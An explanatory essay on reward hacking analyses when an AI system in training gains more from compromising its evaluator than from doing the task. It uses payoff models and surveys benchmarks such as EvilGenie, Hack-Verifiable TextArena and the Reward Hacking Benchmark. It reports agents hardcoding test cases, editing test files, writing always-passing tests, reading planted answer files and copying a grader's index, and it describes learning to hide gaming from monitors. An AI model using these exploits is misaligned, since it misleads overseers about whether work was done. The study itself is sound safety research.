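# When compromising an evaluator becomes cheaper than achieving the intended outcome

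## What does the argument claim, and what does it assume?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs software on a user's behalf. Developers often train and test such agents with unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check whether it returns the expected result. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that miscounts the days between two dates. The agent can find the fault and correct it. It can also add a few lines that return the right answer for the dates in the tests and leave every other date wrong, or open the test file and change it so that every test passes. All three approaches earn the same score. One argument in AI safety holds that when faking success is easier than repairing the program, a system that training has optimised for the score will fake success.

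The *intended outcome* is what the people who set the task want to happen, here a program that counts days correctly. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the score. For the coding agent, it is the test suite and the script that runs it (the harness). For other systems, it may be a trained model, a human judge, or the sensors and institutions they rely on. Passing the tests is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for working code. An *honest solution* earns the score by achieving the intended outcome, and an *exploit* earns it without doing so. *Gaming*, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means using an exploit, for example by special-casing the dates in a test or altering the scorer. *Tampering* is gaming that changes the evaluator or the information that reaches it. Editing the test file is tampering, but memorising the test dates is not, because it leaves the tests unchanged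 and relies on what they fail to cover.

Researchers have built test beds around this example. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where it is easy to hardcode the test cases or edit the test files. They observed explicit gaming by two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the proxy and the intended outcome. Their agents can see tests that exercise each feature alone, but not the tests that combine those features as a real user would. The researchers measure gaming by the difference between the two pass rates, though ordinary bugs can also produce a difference even when an agent isn't gaming the tests.

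Attempts to compromise an evaluator do not always succeed. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) ran an automated review of one model's attempts at its training tasks and flagged tampering with the tests in 3.69% of runs and with the harness in 8.25%. The team had already hardened the environment, and the flagged runs passed less often (47.29% and 41.47%) than the model's runs as a whole (59.99%). It is also not always clear what counts as an attempt. The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an action only if the agent carries it out and its purpose is clear from the commands themselves. The audit excluded eleven borderline cases, including measurements that an agent made during development using an edited copy of a checker.

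Papers also define these terms differently. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use "tampering" only for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and treat "gaming" a reward function as separate. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) counts manipulating the measurement as a kind of reward hacking. This broader usage is more convenient here because both tampering and gaming produce a score without the outcome. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, since a better specification can close a blind spot, while tampering calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its own reward signal. Everitt and colleagues also distinguish influence on the reward function from influence on its inputs. Editing the test file changes the function, whereas an agent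 can change the input by returning an object that compares as equal to everything, so the test passes whatever the program computed.

Developers can also choose what they optimise. *Outcome-based training* optimises a system on the score of its final results, whatever steps produced them. Developers can instead use *process-based training*, which optimises it on whether each step looks right to a supervisor. A supervisor of the coding agent would review its diagnosis of the fault and each edit, and could mark down a change to the test file even if the tests then passed.

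### The argument as Ought stated it

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the argument in April 2022 in a post for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* is mainly a case for process-based training, and the argument about evaluators is one of its reasons for avoiding outcome-based training. Developers cannot write down a long-term objective such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so they use proxies, which do not fully distinguish "things seem good" from "things are good". As machine learning systems get smarter, more and more optimisation goes into producing high evaluations on those proxies, and Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that eventually all of it will. They conclude that if "it's easier to make evaluations high by compromising sensors", by corrupting institutions or by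 any other bad action, "this will eventually happen".

The argument applies beyond unit tests. One of Ought's examples is an outcome-based business adviser that learns to make decisions about trades, product launches and hiring from the returns that follow, and so favours whatever looks good in hindsight. Its evaluator includes the company's accounts, so false accounts can raise its score just as good trades can. The post extends the reasoning to AI takeover, a scenario that the researcher Ajeya Cotra developed at length later the same year.

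The authors claimed almost no new ideas and credited any there were mainly to the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Christiano is also the main source of the writer Holden Karnofsky's version of process supervision.

The worry about flawed objectives is older still. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its eyes, and a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases of behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, the designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's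 bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which was easier than picking it up and placing it.

Ought's sentence is a conditional claim about what will happen if subversion is the easier route. It does not show that subversion is easier now or becomes easier as systems improve. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also makes a conditional claim. According to its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, developers may inadvertently build powerful systems that corrupt their measurements "if tampering with sensors is easier than actually achieving our goals". One remedy ARC considers is to harden the sensors until tampering is harder than the task, which would be pointless if tampering were always easier.

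In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that training pushes models into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores take less computation there, and that models learn to exploit whatever makes the evaluator easier to satisfy than the task. That may well be right in many cases, but it assumes that compromising the evaluator is easier than achieving the intended outcome, which Stuhlmüller and Byun left open.

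Whether a route is "easier" in training depends on how often the system comes across it when trying things, how reliably it scores, and what penalty follows if someone notices. This is different from the effort a programmer might want to save. Changing one line of a test file takes little effort, for example, but it isn't an easy route for an agent that has no permission to write to the file.

### The five premises

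To turn the conditional into a prediction, one has to fill in what the post leaves implicit. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Some high-scoring behaviour does not achieve the intended outcome.
2. Optimisation strengthens whatever scores highly, however the system obtained the score.
3. The system can find the exploit.
4. As tasks get harder, honest work becomes costly faster than subversion of the evaluator does.
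5. Detection and repair do not keep pace with new exploits.

Premises 1 to 3 support the modest conclusion that training will tend to produce a system that uses an exploit where doing so is already easier than achieving the intended outcome. Premises 4 and 5 make this a forecast about increasingly capable systems doing increasingly difficult work.

Premise 1 concerns the gap between score and outcome. Wang and colleagues write this gap as Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r*\*(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the task, *y* the system's output, *r*\* the true objective (which nobody observes) and *r̃* the score. When a system games the evaluator, the gap is large and negative because the score is high and the outcome is poor. Gaming is possible because an evaluator compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated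 one may both earn full marks. Unit tests have the same weakness. The Qwen Team builds training tasks from real repairs to public software, and it accepts a set of tests if the program fails them before the repair and passes them afterwards. This shows that the tests can distinguish those two versions of the program, but not how they would score the many other versions an agent might write.

Amodei and colleagues pointed out that even if the tests were flawless, some machine has to compute the score, and an agent with enough access could interfere with that machine. If premise 1 is false, a high score guarantees the intended outcome and there is nothing to exploit. Wang and Huang (2026) treat this as a limiting case in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their economic model, the quality of a piece of work has *N* dimensions, the evaluator covers only *K* of them,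 and an optimised agent puts too little effort into the rest. This result no longer holds when *K* equals *N*, which they consider technically possible in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) but unrealistic for general AI.

Premise 2 concerns how outcome-based training responds to the gap. In a typical set-up, the agent attempts a task many times, the evaluator scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely in future, regardless of how the agent obtained the score. The Qwen Team explains that when an incorrect program passes its tests, the reward is too high and training reinforces the incorrect behaviour. Wang and Huang use a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, for the degree to which the evaluation, rather than an internalised version of the designer's aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If a quality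 is worth *w* to the designer but the evaluator does not cover it, the agent in their model gives it a weight of only (1 − λ)*w*, so the distortion disappears when λ = 0.

Without premise 2, an easy, obvious exploit could go unused. Gaming might still occur for other reasons. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task that a user describes to it. Task gaming can arise without a faulty reward, for instance after training on documents about reward hacking. Ought's argument explains only the gaming that optimisation has rewarded, and a model's cheating on a test is not, on its own, evidence that training rewarded cheating.

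Premise 3 is needed because training cannot reinforce an exploit that never occurs. Krakovna and colleagues observed that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designer wanted. ARC similarly suggests that sensors seem hard to protect against a powerful AI but much easier to protect against randomly generated actions, so successful tampering would require a system that is in some sense trying. In the date example, the search for an exploit is short because an agent that looks through the project for the fault will also come across the test file. The search could be very long for a network of sealed cameras. If premise 3 is false, the exploit goes unused for now, but a later, more capable system may find it.

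Premise 4 supplies the condition that Ought's sentence leaves open with "if". A programmer might need ten minutes to repair a date function and a year to rebuild a payroll system, but changing a test file so that it reports success takes about as long in either case. Where that pattern holds, subversion becomes easier than achieving the intended outcome once tasks are difficult enough. Whether it holds depends on *evaluator robustness*, meaning how much skill, effort and luck it takes to get a high score without achieving the intended outcome. It also depends on whether developers can raise robustness as they set harder tasks.

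Wang and Huang propose a related premise, in which the shift toward gaming depends on the agent's capability rather than the task's difficulty. They conjecture that an agent below a capability threshold *B*\* devotes all its resources to production, while an agent above it diverts some to making its output harder to evaluate, because further production brings diminishing returns. They give only a partial analysis of this conjecture. If premise 4 is false, gaming remains a problem only for particular, badly guarded tasks. Once developers had made tampering take more resources than honest work, they could move on to harder tasks without losing that margin.

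An easy exploit also matters less if someone finds and closes it within a week. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought that developers of relatively simple systems could often correct such problems in the ordinary course of development, as when testing reveals a broken feedback loop in a system that places advertisements. Premise 5 is that this kind of repair does not keep pace. Wang and Huang give one reason. Connecting an agent to one more tool takes a roughly constant amount of work, but checking how the new tool interacts with each of the *t* tools already in place takes work proportional to *t*. For *T* tools, the total work of adding capability therefore grows like *T*, while the total work of evaluating every pair of tools grows like *T*².

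The Qwen Team describes the contest as a cycle. A verifier guides training until the model outpaces it, gaming may then appear, and an improved verifier can guide training again for a while. If developers can keep improving the verifier in time, premise 5 is false and gaming is an ongoing problem they can manage, much as they patch security holes. But a long run of successful repairs would not prove that they can keep doing so. ARC warns that repeatedly hardening measurements could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

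## When does gaming an evaluator pay better than doing the task?

An exploit can have an advantage over an honest solution because it takes less effort, is more likely to earn the reward, or is easier for training to find. The last two are often decisive, since much training does not penalize effort. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on coding problems by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described under premise 2. They gave 0.5 points for a program that compiled and 3 more if it passed the full tests or used a deliberate loophole, so a ten-line answer could earn as much as a hundred-line one. Where effort does matter, it is often because a limit on length or time cuts off long honest solutions, making them less likely to succeed.

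What counts as easier can therefore change during a single training run. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) follows two small language models that were allowed to rewrite the tests for their coding problems. For roughly the first ten steps, their rewrites failed to earn the reward, and the models shifted from gaming towards honest attempts. They solved few of the problems, which were of medium and high difficulty. Then they began to replace the test logic with print statements that always pass, and successful gaming dominated the rest of the run. Rewriting a test presumably took about the same effort throughout, but the models had now found a rewrite that worked.

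### The value of a single attempt

Consider one attempt at one task, by an agent that picks whichever route has the higher expected value. Let *R* be the reward for a passing score, *p_h* the chance that an honest attempt earns it, and *c_h* the cost of the effort. For gaming, let *p_g* be the chance that the exploit produces a passing score, *c_g* its cost, *q* the chance that someone catches an exploit that has worked, and *L* the penalty if they do. Gaming pays better when

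*p_g*((1 − *q*)*R* − *qL*) − *c_g* > *p_h R* − *c_h*.

Suppose honest attempts succeed 30% of the time and the exploit works 60% of the time, but 20% of working exploits are caught. The reward is 1, the penalty is 1, and the effort for either approach is valued at 0.05. Gaming is then worth 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.05 = 0.31, and honest work is worth 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. The two would break even if the honest success rate rose to 0.36. Raising the penalty to 2 instead reduces the value of gaming to 0.19, so honest work is worth more. Effort doesn't affect either comparison because it is the same for both approaches.

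The same inequality gives the catch rate at which gaming stops paying. If the two costs are equal, it is

*q*\* = (1 − *p_h*/*p_g*) × *R*/(*R* + *L*).

With the reward still at 1 and the exploit still working 60% of the time, the required catch rates are:

| Honest success rate | No penalty beyond losing the reward | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 3% | 95% | 48% | 32% |
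| Close to zero | 100% | 50% | 33% |

Harder tasks lower the honest success rate, so deterring gaming requires better detection, as premise 4 would suggest. A penalty limits how good detection has to be. If the penalty is twice the reward, catching slightly more than a third of working exploits makes gaming worse than trying honestly and failing, however hard the task is. If the only consequence is losing the reward, detection has to become nearly perfect as honest success becomes rare. Whether detection keeps pace (premise 5) therefore matters more than difficulty once developers penalise gaming.

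Large penalties are risky when the check makes mistakes. Suppose it also flags 10% of the honest solutions that pass, and the penalty is 2. Honest work is then worth only 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2) − 0.05 = 0.16, so gaming, at 0.19, is again worth more.

The catch rate also cannot come from the evaluator that the exploit has fooled. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse training against a fixed program that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They prove that the complete record of training (prompts, answers, verdicts and everything computed from them) looks statistically the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor that relies on this record alone can tell the two cases apart. Catching exploits requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of accepted answers.

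### What one round of training reinforces

To compare the expected values of gaming the evaluator and doing the task, an agent has to know about both options. Training instead acts on the attempts the system happens to make, so its effect depends on the mix of attempts that are rewarded.

Suppose that 1% of attempts use an exploit that always scores and the rest are honest. If honest attempts succeed half the time, 10,000 attempts contain 100 rewarded exploits and 4,950 honest successes, so exploits make up about 2% of the attempts that training rewards. If honest attempts succeed once in a thousand, there are only about 10 honest successes, and exploits make up about 91%. Only the honest success rate differs between the two cases. If *e* is the share of attempts that use the exploit and *s* is the honest success rate, the exploit's share of rewarded attempts is *e*/(*e* + (1 − *e*)*s*).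 With *e* at 1%, this share exceeds one half when *s* is below about 1%.

One simple way to train a system is to have it imitate only its rewarded attempts. If it imitated them perfectly, gaming on the hard task would rise from 1% of attempts to 91% in one round. On the easier task, the exploit succeeds only twice as often as honest work, so the odds of gaming would double each round. Gaming would still make up more than half of all attempts after seven rounds, unless honest work had improved by then.

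The training algorithm can also amplify a rare success. Deng and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which makes several attempts at each problem and measures how many standard deviations each score is from the group's average. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and there are 16 attempts in a group. If eight attempts earn the reward, each counts for +1. If only one does, through an exploit, it counts for about +3.9. If none does, the group provides no training signal. On a problem beyond the system's ability, one working exploit can therefore provide all of the training signal. Gaming took over sooner when Deng and colleagues put the easy problems first and the hard ones last. They suggest this may be because correct answers were scarce and so competed only weakly with exploits, though they did not isolate that cause.

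### How gaming spreads over a training run

The *replicator equation* extends this from one round to many. It comes from evolutionary game theory, and Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, use it as a starting point for designing learning algorithms. In the equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to the share it already has and to the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. Let *x* be the share of attempts that use the exploit, and let *r_g* and *r_h* be the average rewards from gaming and from honest work. The average over all attempts is *x r_g* + (1 − *x*)*r_h*, so

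d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*r_g* − *r_h*).

Dividing by *x* gives the rate at which the logarithm of the gaming share changes, a step that *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) also takes. Doing the same for the honest share and subtracting gives

d/d*t* ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = *r_g* − *r_h*.

The left-hand side is the rate of change of the log-odds of gaming, which equals the reward for gaming minus the reward for an honest attempt. If gaming is rewarded even slightly more, its log-odds rise steadily until honest attempts have almost disappeared.

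So a small initial share of gaming is less reassuring than it looks. Starting from 1%, gaming reaches half of all attempts after 4.6/(*r_g* − *r_h*) units of time. If the exploit always scores, this takes about 4.6 units when honest attempts succeed once in a thousand and about 9.2 when they succeed half the time. In the second case, gaming becomes the majority even though it starts with only 2% of the rewarded attempts.

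Both rewards are fixed in these figures, but in practice they can change. Training can teach the system to do the task, which raises *r_h* and narrows the gap, and developers can lower *r_g* by catching exploits. In the single-attempt example, ignoring the costs, which are equal, gaming yields 0.36 and honest work yields 0.30, so gaming becomes more common. With a penalty of 2, gaming yields only 0.24, so it dies out.

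Real training algorithms follow the replicator equation only approximately. Hennes and colleagues show that a standard method, softmax policy gradient, multiplies each strategy's update by the probability of that strategy, so rare strategies grow very slowly. With only two strategies, the log-odds of gaming change at a rate of 2*x*(1 − *x*)(*r_g* − *r_h*). Starting from 1%, gaming takes 54/(*r_g* − *r_h*) units of time to reach half of all attempts, compared with 4.6/(*r_g* − *r_h*) under the replicator equation. Starting from 0.1%, the numerators are 506 and 6.9. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), idealised GRPO follows this slower equation on its own and the replicator equation when combined with a penalty on large changes in behaviour (KL regularisation). In both versions the reward gap determines whether gaming grows or shrinks, but the initial frequency of the exploit matters far more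 in the slower one.

At *x* = 0, neither rule changes anything. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives an idealised GRPO update that multiplies each answer's probability under a reference model by a weight that depends on the answer's reward. An answer with zero probability therefore stays at zero, whatever its reward. A single practical update behaves similarly. In the equations of *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), the reward from an attempt directly strengthens only the action the system took. Every other action moves the opposite way, in proportion to its own probability. An exploit the system hasn't tried can thus gain a little when another action does badly, but it gets no credit for the reward it would have earned.

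A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so in practice, whether an exploit turns up depends on how probable it is and how many attempts developers can run. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts and is almost certain to appear in a million. The 325 training runs in Deng and colleagues' dataset averaged about 59,000 attempts each, and such an exploit would have a 45% chance of appearing in a run of that length. Chance may help explain why their repeated runs of the same recipe began gaming the evaluator at different times. They also found that making more attempts per problem could bring gaming on sooner, as one would expect if the main obstacle is finding the exploit.

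### When one network produces both behaviours

In the two-strategy equation, training can strengthen gaming and honest work independently. But a neural network produces both from the same parameters, so strengthening one can strengthen the other.

Moya and colleagues study the case where correct answers and accepted wrong answers earn exactly the same reward. With no reward gap, the replicator equation would leave their relative shares unchanged. In a network, the wrong answers can still gain ground. Let *s_G*, *s_H* and *s_N* be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make correct, accepted-but-wrong and rejected answers more likely, and let *h* be the wrong share of accepted answers. That share grows when

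(*s_H* − *s_G*) · (*s_G* − *s_N*) + *h*‖*s_H* − *s_G*‖² > 0.

The first term, leakage, is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also pushes the network towards the exploit. It can also be negative, which slows gaming. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and increases with *h* if the directions stay the same, so gaming can reinforce itself. In a small simulated learning problem, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose along with reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the recorded period.

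Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The experiment shows how strongly training can amplify an exploit, but it gives little evidence about whether a model would find one on its own, because each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits and earlier training had already taught the model to copy such answers.

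Exploits can also spread from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the chances of a correct answer, an exploit and any other failure on each problem, and lets rewards on one problem affect behaviour on the rest. The three problems that tended most strongly to spread gaming came from different areas of programming, and in each the model had written a shortcut or hardcoded some answers. An exploit that at first never appears on a problem can therefore become common there because training rewarded a similar one elsewhere.

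This also weakens forecasts based only on the initial hack rate. Some models that gamed more often before training took longer to reach the point where half their attempts were exploits. The simulator learned from ten runs of a smaller model and predicted the typical onset for eight unseen recipes on a larger one with an error of 11.3%, while estimates from five actual runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%. This is good evidence that gaming grows in a regular pattern, though all the problems came from one pool and the researchers had planted the loopholes.

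### What a scoring rule can and cannot induce

Economists study a similar choice as a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it cannot fully observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model an agent that divides its effort among several tasks. When the tasks compete for the agent's attention, paying more for performance on the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. The model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

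A bigger reward for a good proxy can thus make the outcome worse. Something similar happens in the single-attempt example. Honest work was the better route with the penalty at 2, but if the reward for a pass is doubled as well, gaming is better again, by 0.67 to 0.55.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can induce honest effort. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A student can raise both scores by studying, only the test score by cheating, or only the homework score by copying. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Gaming raises either score faster than studying does, but the teacher can still make studying the best choice by counting the two scores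 equally towards the grade. An hour of studying then adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5.

The teacher's method fails once gaming raises scores fast enough. To match one hour of studying, the student needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, which is more than an hour in total. If each kind of gaming added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 of an hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading scheme can then induce studying, provided that higher scores never lower the grade. They also show that if any such scheme can induce studying, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

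For AI evaluators, this supports using several different checks that an honest solution passes together and an exploit has to defeat one at a time. With *n* equally productive exploits that each defeat one check, each would have to be more than *n* times as productive as honest work before gaming became the better choice. Tampering can remove that protection. If the student can alter the gradebook and raise both scores by 3 points an hour, 2/3 of an hour of tampering matches an hour of studying, and no weighting of the scores makes studying the better choice. Similarly, adding more unit tests does little to deter an agent that can edit the script that reports all their results. A penalty for detected tampering could still deter it, because the proof does not cover rules under which a higher score can leave the agent worse off.

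Later work in *strategic classification*, the study of how people adapt to automated decisions, adds chance and cost to the choice between gaming and improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) defines the value of an action as the increase in the chance of acceptance minus the action's cost, much like the single-attempt inequality. It assumes that improvement costs more than gaming but tends to raise an applicant's score further. Suppose that studying costs 0.4 and reliably adds 10 points to an exam score, while cheating costs 0.1 and adds anything from 0 to 10 points with equal probability. An applicant who is 1 point short of the pass mark gets more value from cheating (0.8 against 0.6), while one who is 5 points short gets more from studying (0.6 against 0.4). The two options are equal for an applicant who is 3 points short. In the paper's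 analysis, a firm that anticipates this behaviour sets a stricter threshold, which encourages more applicants to improve.

In that example, gaming appeals to people who are close to succeeding, and a harder target pushes applicants towards honest work. Ought's argument predicts the opposite for AI systems. The two differ because they make different assumptions about whether gaming or honest work raises the score more. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh set aside the case in which one action both takes less effort and is more effective, since every agent would prefer it. An exploit that always passes a test suite, on a task the system can rarely do, falls into that case. Whether a harder task encourages gaming therefore depends on whether the exploit remains reliable as honest success becomes less likely.

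### Where the comparison with a paid agent fails

Effort is a burden to a worker but usually not to a model in training, and the developer pays for the training. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI benchmarks, with the laboratory as the agent. The laboratory chooses how much to spend on different kinds of training, and it spends more where it can raise benchmark scores cheaply. Saving effort is therefore a good explanation for why a laboratory might neglect abilities that no benchmark measures, but a poor guide to which of two equally long answers training will reinforce.

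Penalties also affect employees and AI systems differently. When a company doubles the penalty for expenses fraud, its employees may change their behaviour before anyone is caught. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty changes the system's behaviour only after an attempt incurs it, and it discourages that particular way of gaming more directly than gaming in general. Suppose two exploits each work 60% of the time, a monitor catches the first 50% of the time and the second 5% of the time, and the penalty is 1. If the system uses them equally often, gaming has an average net value of 0.22, less than the 0.25 from honest work. But the second exploit has a net value of 0.49, so training will favour it over both honest work and the first exploit. Deng and colleagues cite this kind of adaptation as a reason for caution about including monitors in the reward, since models may learn to hide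 gaming from them.

In some economic models, repeated evaluation favours genuine improvement over gaming. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes Harris and colleagues' extension of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, in which improvement carries over to later rounds but gaming must be repeated each time. This lets the evaluator induce a wider range of desirable behaviour. Training a neural network offers no such advantage, because a reinforced exploit persists in the network just as a skill does, and can spread to other problems.

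Finally, a paid agent wants the money, but a system in training need not represent its reward or care about it. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network. The payoff inequality predicts whether training will strengthen gaming the evaluator or doing the task when both are available, but not whether the resulting system aims at reward or has only acquired habits that used to be rewarded. Closing the exploit after training would reveal the difference: a system that aimed at reward would have a reason to look for another exploit, while a system with a habit might go on editing test files that no longer affected its score.

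## Do models game more when the task is harder or the exploit easier?

The payoff inequality predicts more gaming when honest work becomes less likely to succeed, and less when an exploit becomes harder to find or use. Testing either prediction requires changing one of these factors while holding the other fixed. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to do this with models that are already trained. They show how existing systems respond to difficulty, but not what further training would reinforce.

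### Harder games and better-hidden answers

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in a collection of text-based games. Their test bed, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, gives the agent a simulated file system to explore while it plays. In each of the three games they used to study difficulty, the agent can find the answer in a file or exploit a bug in the game's source code, which it can also read. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right, the bug fills out any guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. The bug in Tower of Hanoi lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which the rules forbid, and the bug in 15-Puzzle lets any two neighbouring tiles swap places. Because the researchers planted these exploits, software can record each use without anyone interpreting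 a transcript.

Each game had five levels of difficulty:

| Game | What changes | Easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Number of guesses | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Number of disks | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | Random moves that shuffle the board | 5, 15, 25, 35, 50 |

Five models (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5-Codex) played each game 10 times at each difficulty level, for a total of 750 games. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. In one two-guess game of Wordle, a model read the source code before guessing, noticed the bug, searched the file system, found the answer file and entered the word.

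A two-guess game of Wordle takes less work than a six-guess game but is much harder to win. Suppose the secret word comes from a list of 2,000. Each of the five letters gets one of three colours, so the first guess can produce at most 3⁵ = 243 patterns, and the player can try only one word for each. Even perfect play then wins at most about 12% of games. The answer file is just as useful in both games, so *p_h* falls while *p_g* stays the same. A model that cheated only to save effort would have less reason to cheat in the two-guess game.

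The Tower of Hanoi results are harder to interpret because some apparent hacks may be mistakes. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable model may trigger a planted bug inadvertently, and longer solutions give it more chances to do so. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, which is 7 moves for three disks and 127 for seven. If a model mistakenly put a larger disk on a smaller one in 1% of its moves, it would do so at least once in 7% of three-disk games and 72% of seven-disk games. The hack rate would then rise steeply with difficulty without any deliberate cheating. Wordle gives better evidence because a model is unlikely to open an answer file or submit a one-letter guess by mistake.

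Ten runs are also too few to estimate the hack rate precisely for any single combination of model, game and level. If a model cheats in three of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true hack rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The evidence is the similar trend across most combinations, rather than the size of any one step.

For the reverse test, Roth and colleagues kept the game as Wordle, and the hack rate fell as they made the answer file harder to reach. Each model played 30 times at each of six levels. At level 0, the prompt gave the file's location. At level 1, the agent had to list its home folder to find the file. Levels 2 to 4 moved the file into subfolders and surrounded it with more irrelevant files, and level 5 also encrypted it and put the key in a separate folder.

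Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 went from 100% at level 0 to 0% at every higher level. Listing a folder takes one command, so effort is unlikely to explain the drop. More likely, these models used an answer when the prompt pointed to it but did not search for one. They may also have treated being told where the file was as permission to read it.

Another experiment supports the idea that finding the exploit is the main obstacle. Roth and colleagues had three of the models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games before they first used the answer file, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. The exploit was available throughout, so it seems the models' knowledge of it had changed.

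Yet models do not use every exploit that is easy to find. In the two-player games, the same folder held one file that revealed the opponent's instructions and another that let the agent insert text into what the opponent would read. Across 12 models, agents read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% of runs on average but edited the opponent's input in 3.8%. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 60% and 5.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did both about equally often (34.3% and 31.4%). Models may avoid the edit because it looks more like misconduct, or because they don't see how it would help them win.

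Raising the stakes barely changed the hack rate, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure. Some prompts told the models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and others that a different model would replace them if they lost. A model comparing expected payoffs should have hacked more, because a larger reward for winning favours the route more likely to win, which in a hard game is often the exploit. The inequality may therefore predict how models respond to difficulty even if they don't calculate it.

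### When honest work takes longer

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on office-like computing tasks rather than games. Its four task families are building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, making a program faster, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, and agents have 15 minutes for a task. A grader that the agent can't access recomputes the correct result. Separate rules search the record of the agent's actions for exploits, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

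In one log task, the agent receives 50 megabytes of server records and must list the requests that meet certain conditions. Reading the log, filtering it and writing the answer honestly takes about eight tool calls (commands or other actions through the agent's software). In one run, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 instead found an index that the grader had left nearby and copied the precomputed answers in two calls. When Thaman removed the index, the same agent did the search honestly, so it was able to do the task but had taken the shorter route.

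Thaman then gave 13 models harder variants of the tasks, which raised the median length of a successful honest run from 12 tool calls to 23. The exploit rate rose for every model. These are some of the results:

| Model | Standard variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
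| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

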